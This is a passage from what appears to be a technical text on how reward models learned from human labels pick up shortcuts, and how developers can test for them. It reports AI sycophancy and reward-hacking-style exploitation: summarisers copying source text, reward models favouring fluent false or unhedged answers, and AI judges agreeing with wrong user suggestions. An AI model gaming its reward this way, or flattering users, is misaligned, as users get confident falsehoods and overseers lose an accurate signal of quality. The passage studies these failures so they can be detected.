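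To test whether the model copied indiscriminately, the researchers looked at texts whose opening words would make a poor start to a summary: 3,762 Reddit posts beginning with a word such as "hi" or "okay", and 297 news articles beginning with a label such as "Winner:". The model began its summary with the post's first three words for 28.3% of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those with such openings. For news articles, the figures were 77.6% and 1.4%. The model could evidently skip these openings, but GPT-2 did so even before training on feedback, so the researchers could not establish that the reward model had learned anything more than a preference for copying.

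The researchers also read 30 summaries of each type and counted those that made only statements supported by the text.

| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news | How often labellers preferred the copying model to it (Reddit, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 6/30 | 6/30 | 96%, 91% |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 8/30 | 19/30 | 97%, 80% |
| Trained to imitate, then on feedback | 11/30 | 20/30 | 80%, 74% |
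| Trained on feedback alone (the copying model) | 26/30 | 29/30 | – |

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying may be the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model copied some of the time and was accurate when it did, so labellers who penalised inaccuracy would have reinforced the habit. Alternatively, some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, without asking whether the copied sentences summarised the text well. The researchers pointed out that the first explanation does not account for the labellers' strong preference for copied text over the human-written reference summaries. They concluded that the labellers had evaluated something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

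### How far accuracy justifies the copying

The defence of copying is strong when the copied text is compared with the other models' summaries. Most of those models' Reddit summaries contained unsupported statements, so a careful judge who cared about faithfulness would often have picked the copied text too.

The comparison with human references is harder to settle, but later work by Stiennon and colleagues helps. Their labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54. The researchers examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which the copied sentences won by at least three points. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. The references came from highlights on the news sites, which often assumed that the reader had seen the headline.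 The copied sentences were also about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. The researchers concluded that their labellers had been reasonable.

The two groups of labellers disagreed on Reddit posts. The earlier group preferred the first three sentences to the original poster's summary on 97% of posts, but simple copying did poorly with the later group. The defence therefore seems sound for news and much weaker for Reddit. The comparison is not exact, because Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short and very long reference summaries, many of which were poor.

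If labellers agree more with one another than with careful readers, they may share a shortcut. On Reddit summaries, the 2019 labellers picked the same one of four summaries as another labeller 46% of the time and as a researcher 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and random choices would agree 25% of the time. The gap between 46% and 38% is only suggestive, since the 38% has an uncertainty of about five points.

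### How OpenAI repaired the labelling

In the 2019 project, labels arrived while the policy was training. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead, and worked much more closely with the labellers.

New labellers completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Later, 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them their disagreements. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst. Labellers could also ask questions in a shared chat room and during office hours.

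Labellers also wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. It should also help labellers catch errors in fluent summaries, because someone who has just written "she owes her brother money" is more likely to notice when the post says the reverse.

The agreement rates given earlier, 77% between labellers and researchers and 73% among researchers, date from after these changes. They are for choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%, so they are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures. A rough correction is to calculate

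$$\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

where $p$ is the agreement rate and $c$ is the rate expected by chance. This is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between labellers and researchers it rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54, while between researchers it was 0.48 in the first project and 0.46 in the second. The task was apparently about as difficult for the researchers both times, and the labellers' judgements had moved closer to theirs.

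The 77% comes from comparisons between summaries written by one model. The researchers estimated agreement over the whole training set at 73%. On comparisons with enough labels to test it, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can produce conformity as well as accuracy.

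The copying also went away. The larger feedback-trained model shared 46.0% of its word pairs with the Reddit post, compared with 48.9% for a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries. Better labelling may not be the only reason, because the feedback-trained model also started from a model that imitated human summaries. In the 2019 project, the model with that starting point copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, even though it was trained on the old labels.

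Ziegler and colleagues suggested another way to make labelling less ambiguous, which is to ask people to describe or correct a summary's problems instead of choosing the best summary. Two labellers may disagree about which problem is worst but agree that each has found a real one.

### Confident tone, fluency and missed errors

Judges who pay attention can still miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, including news summaries. Another group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the score with Lasso regression, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors and misrepresentations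 of the source lowered it much less. This may be partly because the first group missed factual errors, while refusals are easy to spot.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. These instructions might have changed the true number of errors, so the researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

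The evidence that style hides false statements applies to confident tone but not to complex language. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found fewer such errors in complex texts. However, crowdworkers underestimated repetition in both complex and assertive texts.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Better answers may simply sound more confident, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the experiment, which changed the tone deliberately. However, the experiment judged accuracy by the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

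Judges may also forgive a false statement when the rest of a summary is correct. Benchmarks usually count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that human labels are often closer to an average across sentences. If one sentence in three is false, the strict rule gives a score of 0 and the average gives 0.67. They had five language models judge each sentence, then compared both scores with people's verdicts on the whole summary. The average matched those verdicts better with all five models on two benchmarks, and with three of the five on the other two.

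The language models' mistakes alone could produce this pattern, since a single wrong judgement completely changes the strict score. The researchers therefore checked that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. They also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models objected to the same sentence. Of the 78 disputed sentences, 61 were unfaithful. A labeller who judges by overall impression could pass a fluent summary that reverses who owes the money if its other sentences are right.

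Recent evidence on whether raters reward fluency is mixed. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked crowdworkers to rate summaries written by people and by five language models, without knowing which were which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher out of 5 on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that a single overall choice mixes these qualities and can favour fluent text. Yet their raters preferred the human summary overall in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Rating each quality separately may have made them read more closely than a labeller who only picks a winner. Replacing people with a model may not help, since an AI judge in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple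 Imperfect Metrics* (2026) preferred summaries with excessive detail to more cautious ones.

### Predicting choices from surface features

Once developers have measured the properties on their list, they can use logistic regression to estimate how strongly each one predicts the judges' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(q_A-q_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated strengths of the models that wrote the two texts, and $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ text A has, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ is the feature's association with winning. Each additional standard deviation of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$. Stiennon and colleagues used a version of this to correct for length, with the models' identities and the log of the length ratio as inputs.

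Chatbot arenas, websites where people vote between two anonymous answers, use the same method to adjust their rankings. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the method as estimating what people would prefer if all the answers had the same style. It found that length was the most influential style feature. Arena.ai, one of these sites, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

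*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from an arena backed by the French government. An extra standard deviation of bold text, considered on its own, was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when the regression included other formatting, and to 11% when it also included length and features of the language. In the full analysis, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and one of vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds.

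A single vote shows only a small effect. Between two evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. But training could amplify these effects. With $\beta=0.05$, an equivalent reward-model bonus of about 0.10 points would multiply the odds of the extra bold text by about eight under the optimal policy.

The shrinking figure for bold text also illustrates a weakness of the regression, which cannot cleanly separate features that usually occur together. Zilinskas and colleagues add that longer answers may be more complete, in which case adjusting for length removes some real differences in quality. Their adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the new ranking measured capability better.

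For a summariser, the regression should also include a measure of faithfulness from careful readers who did not make the original choices. In the version of the 1,000 invented pairs where labellers ignored fluency, they still picked the more fluent summary in 770 pairs, so a regression on fluency alone gives fluency a coefficient of $\ln(770/230)\approx 1.21$. Adding faithfulness reduces that coefficient to zero. With the original labels, adding faithfulness reduces the coefficient only from about 1.66 to 1.27.

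Careful reading takes time, and it is most useful on pairs where faithfulness and fluency conflict. A random sample of 200 pairs contains about 40 of these. If labellers picked the faithful summary in 60% of those 40, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 points, too wide to rule out random choice. With 200 conflicting pairs, it would be about 7 points.

### Finding features that are not on the list

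A regression can test only the features that someone has thought to measure. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that derives the list of features from the data.

The method starts by converting each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracting one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe data with a few active features at a time, then breaks the difference down. In these experiments it used 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the feature in plain words. The researchers keep a description only if it also fits other pairs. Finally, they estimate each feature's association with the choices, using

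$$P(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma x)$$

where $y=1$ means that the judge chose the first response, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the pair and $x$ is the difference in word count. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the data, so $\beta_j$ measures the association after adjusting for length.

Developers can run the first two steps before paying for any labels, because these steps do not use the judges' choices. The steps identify which preferences a dataset can measure. Judges cannot show a preference for a tone, for example, if the two responses they compare always have the same tone.

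Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a set of Reddit comments. Some of the associations were large.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | −14 |
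| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserting definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasising sustainability | −34 |

Preferences often conflicted between datasets. For example, jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers who combine these datasets may be training a reward model on conflicting preferences.

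On average, the features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. In Community Alignment, some judges had explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being judged, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method is less suited to detecting a preference for fluent falsehoods. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether a response is correct. They also embedded the responses without the prompts. Applied to the summariser, the method might show that labellers favour polished or confident writing, but it probably wouldn't show whether a summary contradicts its post, so careful readers would still have to check for contradictions.

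The features also only correlate with the judges' choices and may not explain them. Three quarters of the judges in Community Alignment placed themselves at the political centre or left, so the large penalty for sustainability probably did not come from hostility to the subject. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even in answers where it is relevant.

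### When a surface preference is a real preference

A labeller's choice is a mistake by their own standards if they would change it after learning what they had overlooked. For example, a labeller who picked a confident summary might reject it after seeing the sentence in the original post that contradicts it. Another might still prefer the longer of two accurate summaries because it covers more, which is a real preference. Developers can tell mistakes from real preferences by showing labellers a sample of their choices again with the relevant evidence marked.

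They can also compare the judges with careful readers. On pairs of summaries from one of their models, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers chose the summary with more copying 62.3% of the time, while labellers chose it 58.0% of the time. Researchers chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time and labellers 54.4%. The labellers favoured copied and longer text no more than the researchers did, so these correlations are not evidence of a shortcut.

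Some preferences are matters of taste. In Community Alignment, judges generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of judges had the opposite preference. Other disagreements are about priorities. Stiennon and colleagues describe two summaries of a post by a bride who was anxious about dress shopping and having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but slightly misstated her doubts, while the other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. Neither group had necessarily misread anything, but clearer instructions could settle such cases.

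A preference can also be real and still conflict with what the developers want. LMArena users who voted against refusals often chose a response with unsafe content, and many presumably knew what they were choosing. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these comparisons. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, without harming its other abilities. Since the voters may have made no error, developers have to justify overriding these votes by reference to the intended task.

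Even a preference that developers accept can turn into a proxy during training. People who prefer a 40-token summary to a 25-token one would not necessarily prefer a 200-token one, and the regression covers only the lengths they saw. Reward models can also exaggerate such preferences. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that human choices correlated with length and formatting, and that the models' predictions did so more strongly.

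## Testing the reward model with controlled edits and missing inputs

As in the robot and Sudoku experiments, a reward model can be accurate on held-out pairs and still rely on a shortcut, because those pairs normally contain the same correlations as the training pairs. Harder pairs can reveal the shortcut. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *DynaCF* that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, scored 92.5% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, it scored 89.0% on the easy pairs but 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, on the hard pairs, where surface style is a poor guide to quality.

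In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Developers still can't choose a reward model by its score alone. The paper reports that the top scorer may not train the best policy, because results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language model. A low score also doesn't show which property misled the reward model. To find out, developers can make controlled edits, which change one property of an output while keeping the rest as constant as possible, or remove part of the reward model's input.

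### A two-by-two test

A developer writes four summaries of the invented post about the woman who lent her brother money, one for each combination of faithfulness and fluency. The reward model then scores them, and these scores are also invented.

| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "I lent my brother money and he hasn't repaid me. Should I raise it before his wedding?" **2.0** | "Lent brother money, not repaid, wedding soon, ask now?" **0.4** |
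| Unfaithful | "I still owe my brother money and his wedding is coming up. How should I apologise?" **1.3** | "Owe brother money, not repaid, wedding soon, apologise how?" **−0.3** |

Fluency adds 1.6 points to a summary's score in both rows, and faithfulness adds 0.7 in both columns. The fluent false summary therefore scores 0.9 points higher than the clumsy true one, which corresponds to a predicted 71% chance that a labeller would prefer it.

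A test that varied only faithfulness would miss this. The reward model prefers the faithful summary in each column, so a developer who inserted errors into fluent summaries would find that it lowered the score for every error. But fluency affects the score more than faithfulness does. On the earlier 1,000 invented pairs, this reward model would pick the more fluent summary whenever the two properties conflicted, and would agree with the labellers 84% of the time, the same rate as a rule based on fluency alone.

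Summaries that are both faithful and fluent still score highest, so training on this reward encourages accuracy when accuracy is easy. When a post is hard to summarise, though, the reward can favour fluency over accuracy. Rewriting a clumsy, accurate summary in smooth prose gains 1.6 points for fluency and loses only 0.7 for inaccuracy, so it raises the score even if the rewrite is certain to introduce an error.

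The two properties can also interact. A better reward model might give false summaries a low score however well they read. Fluency would then raise the score a lot in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one. Developers should therefore look at all four scores as well as the two averages.

A result from one post is weak evidence, so developers should repeat the test on many posts and average the differences. If fluency's effect on the score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across posts, testing 100 posts would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points.

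They should compare scores only within a post. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the usual training loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. If $c(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt $x$ alone, then

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

has the same loss as $r$ and ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order. A summary that scores 1.3 for one post is therefore not necessarily better than a summary that scores 0.4 for another.

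Malik and colleagues make a similar comparison of score gaps in Ties, a part of their benchmark with questions that have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The reward model in the table would fail both conditions.

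### Making the edits

Developers can produce a fluent false summary by asking a language model to corrupt a faithful one. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) gives prompts for several kinds of error. One has the model find the main clause of a sentence and change its verb or object so that it contradicts the source, while keeping the subject and other details similar. Others produce errors about people and things, circumstances, or the links between statements. Developers can produce a clumsy true summary by dropping articles and breaking the grammar while leaving every statement intact.

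They then need to check that each edit did what they intended. People who haven't seen the post can rate fluency, and careful readers can compare the statements with the post. An AI judge can help rate fluency if its instructions separate fluency from truth. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a judge prompt with instructions not to penalise false claims or casual language, and to declare a tie when both texts read equally well.

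A language model asked to change one feature of a response may also fix typos or substitute words it tends to use. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) handles these side effects with a method called RATE. A language model first rewrites a response to add the feature under study, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites and discard the original. Both rewrites have been through the language model, so much of its influence on the style cancels out.

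Developers can also edit real comparisons. Liu, Miao and colleagues strip surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the preferred response, leave the rejected one unchanged, and measure how much the score difference changes and whether the preference flips. In the invented table, the fluent true summary scores 0.7 points higher than the fluent false one. If a developer made the true summary clumsy, it would score 0.9 points lower than the false one, so the preference would flip even though the facts had not changed.

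### What OpenAI's summary reward models had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit reward models with several edits of this kind. Labellers made small changes to improve summaries, and other labellers, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time.

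The researchers also reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the error in the example of the brother's debt. The smaller reward model preferred the original 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%, which is good evidence that they could detect a serious factual error. But the two versions should read about equally well, so the test covers one column of the two-by-two table. It doesn't measure how much better written the reversed version would have to be for the reward model to prefer it.

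Some of the researchers' edits improved a summary while making it shorter, so length and quality conflicted. The larger reward model preferred the improved version of these summaries only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A slightly different tally in the paper's appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%. In that tally, when the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%, so the lengthening edits alone would not have shown a bias toward longer summaries.

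Some artificial summaries revealed other weaknesses.

| Intended to be better | Intended to be worse | Smaller model correct | Larger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human summary of an embarrassing story | The same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

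The last pair comes from a forum for sharing embarrassing stories, not asking for advice, so the extra question is a mistake. The smaller reward model preferred it about two times in three, presumably because many Reddit posts do ask for advice and good summaries of them end with a question. The larger model mostly avoided this error but erred much more often when the title was repeated, so increasing a reward model's size can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another.

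### Length, hedging and agreement in newer reward models

The bias towards length has since reversed in some reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and an older one based on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model. They used school mathematics problems because a correct answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem they took a correct and an incorrect answer of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words.

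A reward model that tracks correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whatever the correct answer's length. The older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Developers should therefore test whether a reward model penalises a property as well as whether it rewards it.

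For confident tone, the researchers used a very small edit. They presented the same answer either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the expression of uncertainty. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should satisfy

$$r(C)\ge r(C+U)\ge r(I+U)\ge r(I)$$

so that hedging costs something when the answer is right and helps when it is wrong. All five reward models broke the last part of this ordering and preferred wrong answers without hedging to wrong answers with it. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. For a summariser, this could mean that "she may wait until after the wedding" loses to "she will wait until after the wedding" even if the post leaves the matter open.

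Fein and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

Some of these errors may have a cause other than sycophancy. The older model favored the suggested answer 63.3% of the time when it was wrong and 60.2% of the time when it was correct, even though the model had answered all these questions correctly before. Adding any text to the question apparently made it less accurate. One of the newer models favored wrong suggestions 58.3% of the time and correct ones 99.6% of the time, which is much clearer evidence of sycophancy. Without the correct suggestions as a control, the two reward models would have looked alike.

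### Comparing the reward model with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues checked whether people share a reward model's preferences by showing them the same edited pairs. They studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and took the majority view of three people on every pair. They tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on one collection of preference data.

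For each feature they calculated two numbers:

$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and $\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]$ is 1 when that difference is positive and 0 otherwise. $h_i$ is 1 when most people preferred the version with more of the feature. Skew is how often the model scores that version higher, and miscalibration is how often the model's ranking differs from the majority's preference.

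Reward models can strongly prefer a feature and still mostly agree with people. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, the highest skew the researchers highlight, but disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, because people usually preferred the list too. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases.

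The reward models favoured sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on roughly 40% of individual pairs. The AI judges were further off, preferring the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Only three people judged each pair, so part of the miscalibration must be noise in the human majority, and even an ideal reward model would show some.

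The preference data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Across the edited pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned strong preferences from slight imbalances in the data.

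Their edits show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. In the paper's example of added length, the short response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and it says that people "may experience" the benefits. The edit adds jargon, new facts and a hedge as well as length. If a reward model prefers the long version, any of these could be the reason, and some could be good ones. The rewriting method reduces accidental changes of style, but it can't separate properties that the instruction changes together. Small fixed edits, such as the hedging phrase used by Fein and colleagues, are easier to interpret, although they may sound less natural.

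### Fluency and probable text

A direct test of how a reward model responds to fluency would add grammatical errors to accurate summaries and compare the drop in score with the drop caused by a factual error. Malik and colleagues list one benchmark, reWordBench, that tests reward models with typos. Much of the other evidence is indirect and comes from AI judges.

Ordinary outputs from current models are not much use for this test because nearly all of them are fluent. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compared systems that turn structured data into sentences. Fluency scores were close to the maximum and differed more between the two AI judges than between the systems. Developers therefore need to write or generate the clumsy versions themselves.

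In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), researchers inserted true but out-of-place statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer, and almost every AI judge then accepted fewer answers as correct. The paper attributes the drop to reduced fluency and argues that fluent reasoning makes judges more likely to accept wrong answers. But the insertions damaged relevance and logical flow, not grammar, so a judge could reasonably have treated them as a sign of confusion.

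Another approach uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. Fluent text, clichés and familiar phrases tend to have low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. The paper suggests that AI judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested pairs of answers, one in English and the other in Chinese, and found only a modest correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured some languages when perplexity was equal.

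Reward models show a similar but weak pattern. Fein and colleagues measured how probable a response was under each of ten language models compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They come from existing text, so the responses could also have differed in quality.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their larger reward model and human labellers preferred whichever of two summaries had the higher probability under a language model. When both summaries came from the same small supervised model, the reward model did so 61.5% of the time and labellers 61.9%. For summaries from the policy trained with feedback, the figures fell to 44.7% and 47.3%. The reward model thus favoured probable text no more than the labellers did. But this measure of probability also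 strongly favoured short summaries, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. A preference for longer summaries could therefore have masked a preference for fluent wording.

AI judges have other biases that can distort a fluency test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured whichever answer came first. They could also prefer an answer lengthened with a repetitive list, although GPT-4 resisted this better than the others. More recently, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two AI judges compare responses from similar policies in both orders. One judge gave the same verdict both times on 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%. A judge choosing at random would agree with itself about half the time, so position must have decided many of these verdicts. Developers who use an AI judge should show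 it every pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge picks the same response both times.

### Scoring a summary without its source

Since judging faithfulness requires the post, developers can remove the post and see how far the reward model's choices change.

Tests that withhold part of the input became well known through work on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise supports a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses, and they often used words such as "nobody" when asked for a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues ran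 the same check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) and, on several of them, did better than always guessing the most common label.

Developers can train a new reward model on the summaries and labels without the posts, and its accuracy measures how well a shortcut could do on this data. They can also withhold the post when their existing reward model scores a summary, which measures how much that model relies on the post. The first test may reveal a shortcut that the existing model did not learn.

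Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested existing reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a worked solution is correct. The researchers generated 32 solutions per question and measured how far each score moved when they removed or changed the question. Removing the question generally moved the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question moved them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones moved them most, especially on school-level problems.

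Removing the question also made little difference to best-of-n sampling. A language model that answered 64.4% of problems correctly with a single attempt reached 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, and 66.1% when the reward model picked without the question in its input.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that their understanding of the question matters less than people assume. The results support the first claim better than the second. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and states what it is trying to find, so a mathematics teacher could often mark it without seeing the question. Changing the numbers also had a large effect, which suggests that the reward models did compare the solution with the question when they had one.

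General-purpose reward models clearly use the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response with its own prompt and with four random others. In seven reward models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest with their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. Scores also fell when the researchers replaced the original task with a related one. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored a post's own title above another title from the same forum 97.2% of the time. People had written both titles, so good prose alone is unlikely to explain the result. But a reward model can pass all these tests by matching the topic, so passing them doesn't show that it would penalize the fluent false summary of the brother's debt, which is also on topic.

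A test that removes the source post therefore needs carefully chosen pairs of summaries. On the 1,000 invented pairs, a good reward model without the post could reasonably score summaries by fluency, and it would still pick the more faithful one 80% of the time. Accuracy without the post on such pairs would not prove that the model ignored the post when it was available.

Pairs work better when both summaries are equally fluent and careful readers have confirmed that only one is faithful. The developer scores each pair with the real post, with no post, and with an unrelated post of similar length, and counts how often the faithful summary scores higher. With the real post, it should nearly always score higher. Without the real post, the rate should be close to 50%, or between about 43% and 57% in a test with 200 pairs. A higher rate means that something in the summaries reveals which one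 is faithful. For example, reversing roles can produce an implausible story, such as a toddler driving her mother to school, which a reward model could reject without using the post.

The rest of the input should stay as it was in training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing only the marker at the end of the text reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of five reward models. The full penalty had been between about 1 and 4 standard deviations. A reward model may also score an empty post unpredictably because such input is unusual, which is a reason to include the unrelated post as well.

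### Changing the source and keeping the summary

One problem with editing summaries is that the edits can also change their fluency, length or tone. The developer can avoid this by leaving the summaries untouched and editing the source post instead, for example by changing who lent the money.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses this design to look for demographic bias. The researchers scored identical responses with prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, and one recent reward model gave higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. Responses also scored slightly higher with the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model was evidently sensitive to single details in the prompt, including some that should not have affected the score.

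For a summariser, the developer needs two posts and two summaries. In post $x$ the woman lent her brother money, and in post $x'$ she borrowed it from him. Summary $y$ is faithful to $x$, and $y'$ is faithful to $x'$. Suppose that the score is the sum of three parts,

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+g(y)+m(x,y)$$

where $c$ depends only on the post, $g$ only on the summary, and $m$ on how well they match. The developer calculates

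$$D=\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]+\big[r(x',y')-r(x',y)\big]$$

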